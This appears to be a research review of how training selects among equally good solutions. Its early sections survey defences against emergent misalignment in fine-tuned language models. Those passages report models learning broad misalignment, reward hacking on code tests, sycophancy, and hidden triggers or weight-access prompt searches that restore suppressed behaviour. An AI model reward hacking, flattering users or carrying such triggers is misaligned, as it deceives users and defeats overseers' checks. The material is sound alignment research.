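The fine-tuning method can determine which solution training reaches. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code. With a rank-32 adapter, 3.4% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% when they updated all the weights. The learning rates differed too, so rank may not be the only cause. They suggest that general misalignment is a shortcut for an adapter with little capacity, while full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the narrow skill. But full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of answers misaligned, which they attribute to medical advice being closer to general misalignment in the model's representations.

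How easily a model moves between solutions may also depend on superficial properties of the data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), switching training examples between advice and code without changing their content reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the apparent recovery of misaligned models after only a few good examples was largely an effect of response length.

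Stopping training early is sometimes enough to prevent broad misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models that became broadly misaligned had on average learned 93% of the insecure-code skill before the misalignment appeared. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* compares a KL penalty with three other defences. The best results overall came from mixing in general instruction examples chosen by how differently an aligned and a misaligned model predict them. Like the disagreement searches, this method relies on examples that distinguish the two solutions.

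### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts instead of the loss. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add an instruction to show the unwanted trait to every training example, then leave it out when they use the model. In one test, all the training answers were in Spanish and capital letters. After training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English, often in capitals.

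They propose that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model's general behaviour. The valley from the cow and camel model can represent this. Let *a* be how strongly the model shows the trait without the instruction, and *k* how much the instruction adds. The instruction is present in every training example, so a simple loss is

L = (1 − a − k)²

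Without an instruction, there is no *k*, so *a* has to rise to 1. With an instruction, gradient descent raises *a* and *k* by the same amount. If the instruction already produces 90% of the trait, *k* starts at 0.9 and *a* at 0, and training ends at *a* = 0.05 and *k* = 0.95. If the instruction has no effect at first, both end at 0.5.

In this model, inoculation selects a different point on a connected valley floor, so it can work even if there is no separate minimum. The calculation also suggests two weaknesses. Inoculation works only if the instruction already produces the trait before training, and the trained model still shows the trait in full when the prompt includes the instruction again.

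Tan and colleagues found that training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three data sets, which covered insecure code, reward hacking, and unpopular tastes in art and music. The models kept the narrow behaviour even without the instruction. A similarly worded instruction that did not mention the flaws in the code gave no protection, so the instruction's meaning matters more than the simple loss implies. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiment with insecure code, inoculation reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a similar result for reward hacking, in which two models exploited a loophole nearly 100% of the time with the instruction and almost never without it.

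Inoculation fails when the instruction can't produce the trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) gives the example of models whose safety training makes them refuse to write hate speech when instructed to. Inoculation did not suppress hate speech in these models after they had learned it from the training data. The paper replaces the instruction with a separately trained adapter, which partly suppressed sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) in a case where the other methods did not.

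The trait can also return. Tan and colleagues found that even the prompt "You write secure code" could bring back broad misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Misalignment*, found similar hidden triggers after inoculation, after mixing in harmless data and after further training on good examples. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt tends to recover more of the behaviour when the model's hidden activity on it is closer to its activity on the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted a trigger's strength better than similarity between the prompts' text.

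In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) replace the English instruction with a new token to keep users from typing the trigger. They teach the original model what the token means, use the token as the instruction during fine-tuning, and then delete it. On their main tasks, typing the English instruction made 12–32% of answers misaligned after ordinary inoculation (in the cases where the test was informative) and at most 8% after inoculation with the token. The table shows two further tasks for one 27-billion-parameter model. Both inoculation methods also used clean training examples.

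| Behaviour | Prompt | No inoculation | English instruction | New token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code that only passes the given tests | Does not ask for it | 96.3% | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| | Asks for it in English | 96.1% | 75.6% | 29.7% |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | Does not ask for it | 29.8% | 17.7% | 27.4% |
| | Asks for it in English | 73.2% | 50.3% | 61.5% |

The token worked for the code but failed for sycophancy and harassment. An attacker with access to the weights could still recover much of the bad advice in two of three models by searching for prompts. Africa and Holmes conclude that the token hides the behaviour without deleting it. In terms of the simple loss, *k* remains large but users can no longer activate it. Africa and Holmes also report that Anthropic used inoculation prompting in training Claude Opus 4.6, and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

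### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes chosen directions from the model's hidden activity during training. Researchers first use interpretability tools to find directions that represent the unwanted concept. If the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length 1, each training step replaces the activity *h* with

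h − VVᵀh

After training, they stop removing these directions and test the complete model.

Suppose the hidden activity in the cow and camel model is (*s*, *t*) and the search removes *t*. The output during training is then w₁s, so w₁ rises to 1 while w₂ receives no gradient and keeps its starting value. If that value is zero, restoring *t* leaves the pure shape model, (1, 0), which is on the same valley floor as the background model. If it is 0.5, the model relies on the background with a weight of 0.5 once *t* is restored.

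According to Drake and Eberstadt, the method reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter coding model and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* describes the method as offering a better trade-off than early stopping but requiring interpretability work on each new model.

Removing too much can prevent a model from learning the narrow task. Nadaf removed a set of directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one, and broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. But a score for the narrow bad behaviour also fell, from 0.902 to zero, so this was not a narrow solution to the training task. Both scores come from ratings of how aligned the answers are, so the experiment can't show whether the model lost a specific skill or just became better behaved everywhere.

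The method of removing the direction also matters. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a fixed amount of a misalignment direction at every step of full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, and the trained models became more misaligned. The table compares this with Nadaf's experiments. Rates can be compared only within a row because the tests differed.

| Intervention during training | Broad misalignment without it | With it | With a random direction |
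|---|---|---|---|
| Remove directions from the activity (Nadaf) | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Remove them from the weight updates (Nadaf) | 26.7% | 26.6% | – |
| Subtract a direction, 7 billion parameters (Drake and Eberstadt) | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5–19.4% |
| Subtract a direction, 32 billion parameters (Drake and Eberstadt) | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |

Subtracting the direction during training acts like an instruction that discourages the trait. If it lowers the trait by *c*, the simple loss becomes (1 − a + c)², and *a* must rise to 1 + c to fit the data. When the subtraction stops, the trait is stronger than it would have been without it. Adding the direction during training leaves the trait weaker, for the same reason that inoculation does. Drake and Eberstadt also suggest that training compensates for the subtraction, but they expect this only where the direction is part of the solution and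 not a shortcut to it.

A direction that works for one data set may not work for another. When Li and colleagues took a misalignment direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from the activity of a model already trained on bad medical advice, the medical model became more misaligned. Longer training can also defeat such constraints. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports that limiting changes to selected internal features worked for one pass through the data, but that misalignment eventually returned with more passes.

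### Searching for a truth direction in a fixed model

An iterated search can also look for different solutions inside a model whose weights never change. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method by Burns and colleagues, looks for a direction in the hidden activity that indicates whether a statement is true. Each question becomes a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A linear probe assigns them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises

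(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second discourages answers near 0.5. Neither uses labels.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that predictions based on any yes-or-no property of the questions can achieve as low a loss as predictions based on truth. The loss is zero for every question if p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question has the property, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 when it does not. The proof does not show that a linear probe can represent every such property or that training would find it.

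Their experiments show that training finds some of these solutions. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and probes from many of the 50 random seeds detected the added word perfectly. When the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. These probes learned the most prominent feature, much as image classifiers learn the easiest one.

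*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) repeated the search 20 times, each time requiring the new probe to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly, and for a question-answering model it was 92% for the first probe and 91% for the second. Some of this accuracy did not depend on training, since untrained random probes reached 75% on some data sets, partly because all of a probe's answers were reversed if most were wrong.

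As with orthogonal input gradients, 20 orthogonal probes are not necessarily 20 explanations. If the hidden activity were 20 copies of one truth signal, (*y*, *y*, …, *y*), each probe could read a different copy, but removing the direction (1, 1, …, 1) would erase them all. Similarly, Roger found that in real models, accuracy fell to about 50% after removing the single direction between the average activity for true and false statements. The first two probes were also wrong on only 8% and 9% of the questions on average, so they must have agreed on at least 83%. A developer of the original method replied that probes which sort statements in roughly the same way are practically equivalent.

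A small example shows that a probe for truth and a probe for Alice's opinion can be separate minima. Suppose the activity has two coordinates, one for whether a statement is true and one for whether Alice agrees with it, and that Alice is right half the time. Moving from the truth probe to the Alice probe reverses the answer to every question Alice gets wrong. At some point on any path between them, the probe gives p⁺ = p⁻ for all of these questions, and the loss on each is at least 0.2. Because they are half of the questions, the average loss must reach at least 0.1 along the path, although it can be almost zero at both ends.

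A real model's activity has thousands of dimensions, so a path between two probes might reverse a few answers at a time and keep the average loss low. Farquhar and colleagues found that training with different seeds can produce different probes, but they did not measure the barriers between them.

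## Choosing among the solutions found

A successful search produces several models that fit the training data about equally well, so training loss is not enough to choose among them. Ordinary validation data have the same weakness. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, notes that models can do equally well on a randomly held-out test set while processing the data in substantially different ways. For example, if every cow in a set of photographs stands in a pasture, so does every cow in a random sample held out from that set.

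A validation set with only a few mismatched photographs can still favour the wrong model. Suppose the shape model misclassifies 6% of animals on any background, and the background model misclassifies every mismatched photograph but no others. If 5% of the validation photographs are mismatched, the shape model scores 94% and the background model 95%. On a balanced set, where half the photographs are mismatched, they would score 94% and 50%.

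Validation data from another source may not help either. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy on one kind of data sometimes closely tracks accuracy on another, but sometimes the two are unrelated or even negatively related. It also reports that methods for choosing a model without labels, such as by how certain its predictions are, have proved unreliable. The choice requires labels from the conditions in which the model will be used, or a person who knows which features should matter.

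### Labels where the solutions disagree

A label helps choose between two models only if they predict different classes for that input. Ross and colleagues therefore suggest prioritizing examples on which the models disagree, as DivDis does when it chooses a head.

The number of labels needed to identify the best model depends on how the models' predictions split on the labeled inputs. Suppose a search has found eight models, each relying on a different feature, and one of them is always right. If four models predict "cow" for a photograph and four predict "camel", labeling it eliminates four models whichever class is correct. Labeling a second photograph that splits the remaining four evenly leaves two models, and labeling a third on which those two disagree leaves one.

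If each photograph has only one feature out of place, one model predicts "camel" and the rest predict "cow". A label of "cow" then eliminates only one model, so finding the right one can take up to seven labels, or about 4.4 on average if all eight models are equally likely to be right. Such photographs may be common, since a cow on a beach can look ordinary in every respect except the ground.

*The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) analyses the strategy of always labelling the input that divides the remaining candidates most evenly. Identifying one of N candidates takes at least log₂ N labels. If no two candidates are identical, there is always an input whose label eliminates at least one, so N − 1 labels are enough.

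These counts assume that neither the labels nor the right model is ever wrong, since one mistake would eliminate the right model. Nowak's version for noisy labels keeps every model and changes its weight instead. After each label, it multiplies the weight of models that agree by 1 − β and of those that disagree by β, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. With β = 0.2, a model that matches all three labels in the even case has a weight of only 51%. Repeating the same divisions with new photographs raises this to 83% after six labels and 95% after nine, if the model keeps matching. Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024), in *All models are wrong, some are useful*, also chose a few informative examples to label, and found the best of many pretrained classifiers with up to 94% fewer labels than the strongest alternative.

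Kay and colleagues also use the models' consensus. Their method, CODA, first treats the class the models jointly favour as a provisional label, then requests the real labels that should help most in identifying the best model. In more than half of 26 tasks, it needed fewer than 25 labels to find a model within one percentage point of the best.

Consensus is a risky starting point after a search for unusual explanations. If seven of eight models rely on the background, the provisional label for a cow on sand will be "camel", and real labels will have to correct that mistake. Kay and colleagues did not test this case separately. Over the first 100 labels, however, CODA did worse than random labelling on four of the 26 tasks, including the Camelyon17 tissue images. Labelling the inputs with the most disagreement did worse than random on 14, perhaps because many of those inputs are ambiguous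 and their labels are a poor guide to accuracy on other inputs.

Overall accuracy may also be the wrong criterion. On the CivilComments data, the most accurate model correctly classified about 98% of the larger class but only 54% of the smaller one. Someone who cares about the smaller class should compare the models' accuracy on each class separately.

### Inspection and interventions

An expert can sometimes reject a rule that every available label supports. Ross and colleagues cite an example from Caruana and colleagues, in which a model trained on hospital records learned that asthma lowers the risk for patients with pneumonia. In the records, patients with asthma did better because they received better care. More records from the same hospitals would probably have confirmed the rule, but a doctor who saw it would know it was dangerous.

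Inspection is easiest when a person can read the whole model. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes TimberTrek, a tool that displays the 1,365 best small decision trees for a set of criminal records so that users can look for one that fits what they know. Another tool, GAM Changer, lets experts edit a model's weights directly. For an image network, an expert usually has only heat maps or concept scores, which can look sensible even when the model relies on the image's background.

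Interventions can show which features each candidate uses. Rudin and colleagues compared models that predict loan defaults from credit records. They shuffled the values of one feature at a time across the records and divided the new loss by the original, so a value of 1.18 means the loss rose by 18%.

| Model | Accuracy | External risk estimate | Recent credit inquiries | Revolving debt burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
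| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

A lender who expects the external estimate to become unreliable could use this table to avoid the boosted trees, even though all four models are about equally accurate. A model may still rely on a feature with a low value if other features carry the same information. The lender also can't learn from this test which features a good model should use.

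### Preferring simple or robust models

Simple models are less likely to overfit and easier to inspect, but the simplest rule may be the spurious one. On the digit-and-vehicle images, choosing the simplest model would mean choosing one that relies on the digit, as models from ordinary training do. Simplicity also doesn't help in choosing between the pure shape model and the pure background model, since each uses one feature.

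Which solution is most robust depends on the kind of change. If small independent errors, each with variance σ², affect both features, the output has variance (w₁² + w₂²)σ², which is σ² for either pure model and σ²/2 for the even mixture. Someone who wanted robustness to noise would therefore choose the mixture, which outputs 0 for a cow on sand. The shape model would be the choice for robustness to a change of background.

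Simplicity and robustness can also conflict. In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that short lists of if-then rules are vulnerable to an attacker who can change a few features of each example. This kind of simplicity helps privacy, though, because an attacker can learn only a little about the training data from a small model.

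### Keeping several solutions

Averaging the models' predictions avoids choosing one model, but it doesn't resolve a real disagreement between them. The average of the shape and background models is the even mixture, and if most models rely on the background, a majority vote misclassifies every cow on sand. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) points out that averaging may only move the ambiguity from models to ensembles, since many ensembles can also fit the data well.

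The system can also abstain, or ask a person, when the models disagree. Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026), in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, argue that such disagreement matters to the person affected by a decision, because the decision then depends on an arbitrary choice of model as well as on the evidence. If one model recognizes cows by shape and the other by background, the system would ask a person about every cow on sand and answer by itself for every cow in a pasture.

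Abstaining when models disagree requires a limit on which models count. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) studied the largest possible Rashomon set, which includes every assignment of yes-or-no predictions to the records whose expected accuracy is close to the best. With a tolerance of two percentage points, an average member of the set differed from the best model on 5% to 12% of predictions on three data sets. Every person's prediction has some chance of changing within such a set, so a system that abstained whenever any member disagreed would never answer.

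An operator can also use one model and keep the others in reserve. Hsu and colleagues found that a diverse set of models often contains an accurate one that resists an attack on the model in use, so the operator can switch without retraining. However, disclosing more models reduces privacy, because each one gives an attacker more information about the training data.

### Cautious combination of rewards

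An agent with several candidate reward functions can try to do reasonably well on all of them. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong suggests that it could "take a log of them and sum them". Suppose an agent gives a share *x* of its resources to one goal and 1 − x to another, and the goals earn 1.1 and 1 per unit. The plain sum of the rewards is highest when everything goes to the first goal. The sum of the logarithms,

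log(1.1x) + log(1 − x)

is highest at x = 0.5, and multiplying either reward by a constant does not change this. The logarithm falls without limit as a reward approaches zero, so the agent avoids neglecting either goal completely. Armstrong compares this to the value of the Mona Lisa in human lives. People may give very different answers, but most of the answers don't lead to a world without art or a world without people.

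Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected that two extrapolations can be exact opposites in new conditions. Suppose an AI has learned that Filan wants a high bank balance. His past behaviour fits wanting the balance to be high always, but it also fits wanting it to be high until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and low after that. Once the blockchain is that long, the two goals are opposites. If one reward is R and the other is −R, their sum is zero whatever the agent does, and one of the logarithms is undefined. D-BAT's second model can similarly reverse on unfamiliar photographs.

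Armstrong replied that the cautious combination was a placeholder for a fuller method, and agreed that it doesn't work for strictly opposed values. But he argued that if someone really wanted a low balance, there would be evidence of it, such as a plan to withdraw the money on a certain date. Without such evidence, he would ignore the reversal, just as scientists ignore the hypothesis that emeralds are green until some date and blue afterwards.

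The reply is convincing for the blockchain, which has no obvious connection to what Filan wants from his money, but it is less helpful when a change might matter. Filan contrasted the blockchain's length with a change that switched off everyone's consciousness. Armstrong said that human judgement clearly separates the two, so an AI that applied his rule would need that judgement too.

### The case for a large Rashomon set

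Rudin and colleagues see a large Rashomon set, the set of good models, as an opportunity. People can search it for a model that is also interpretable or fair, often without losing accuracy.

There is a geometric argument for simple models. Suppose every complex model lies within a distance δ of some simple model that computes nearly the same function. If the set of good complex models has room for 100 separate balls of radius δ, each ball contains a simple model, so at least 100 simple models are good. On the loan data, a decision tree with only seven leaves reached about 72% accuracy, while seven other methods, including a neural network, scored between 70% and 74%.

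Rudin and colleagues expect large Rashomon sets mainly in noisy tabular data, such as records of loans, crimes or illnesses. Noise makes complex models overfit, so analysts turn to simpler model classes, in which a larger share of the models performs nearly as well as the best one. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that the set can be very small when a complicated rule determines the labels without noise. Their argument is therefore weaker for image recognition, where labels are often nearly certain.

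Once an algorithm has listed the good models, a simple loop over the list can pick the fairest. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a firm can almost certainly find a less discriminatory model with some effort, although the least discriminatory one is hard to find.

Later results partly support this. Dai and colleagues could eliminate the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions while losing less than half a percentage point of accuracy on two data sets and slightly more than two points on a third. But a random model from their set was far less fair than the fairest one, so finding a fair model takes a deliberate search. The set also includes models that ordinary training methods may never reach. On German credit data, eliminating the gap changed the predictions for 11.6% of women but only 3.3% of men.

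Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, tried a more realistic search. They retrained a classifier 100 times and kept the version with the smallest gap between groups on evaluation data. On new data from an income survey, this reduced the gap by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the type of model and how they varied it. On the smaller German credit data, the search did not significantly reduce the gap, and it picked the version that was best on new data less than 2% of the time, compared with 1% for a random choice.

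No set of measurements can settle the choice alone. For example, a rule could approve exactly the creditworthy applicants in the old data and every applicant in the new data. It would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no gap on the new data, but no lender could use it.

Hsu and colleagues cite 2026 evidence that, for small decision trees, the Rashomon set contains models about as good as those trained directly for fairness, robustness or stability. *Falling Trees* (2026) also cites work in which ensembles of models from the set learned faster by choosing which examples to label. Searching for a fair model is easier than searching for one that doesn't rely on a spurious feature, because existing records that include group membership are enough to measure a gap between groups.

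### When the wanted explanation is missing

None of these methods can select an explanation that the search didn't find. For small decision trees, the risk of missing a good explanation is now fairly low. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, report that their algorithm regularly recovers almost the whole Rashomon set. The algorithm in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) lists the trees from best to worst, so stopping it early still returns the best ones, which the previous leading method could miss if stopped early.

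*CASHomon Sets* (2026) notes that the set can be built efficiently for only a few classes of model. For neural networks, researchers usually approximate it by retraining from random starting weights, which can return the same explanation every time. Find-another-explanation has a stopping rule, but stopping shows only that the method finds no more new models, as happens when it starts from the even mixture.

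Labelling only the inputs on which the models disagree can miss an error they all share. If all eight models use some part of the background, they may agree that a cow on sand is a camel, and nobody will label that image. Nowak proposes a safeguard for cases where no model is correct. It uses a third of the labels to choose a model based on inputs that divide the models, a third to choose one based on random inputs, and the rest on inputs where the two models chosen this way disagree. With 300 labels in total, the expected error of the final choice is at most ten percentage points above that of the better of those two models.

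Labeling randomly chosen inputs can also expose an error that all the models share. If the chosen model is right on 100 new random inputs, one can be 95% confident that its error rate on inputs of that kind is below about 3%. This bound does not cover conditions missing from the sample. If every model fails the test, choosing among them will not help, and the search for other solutions has to resume.
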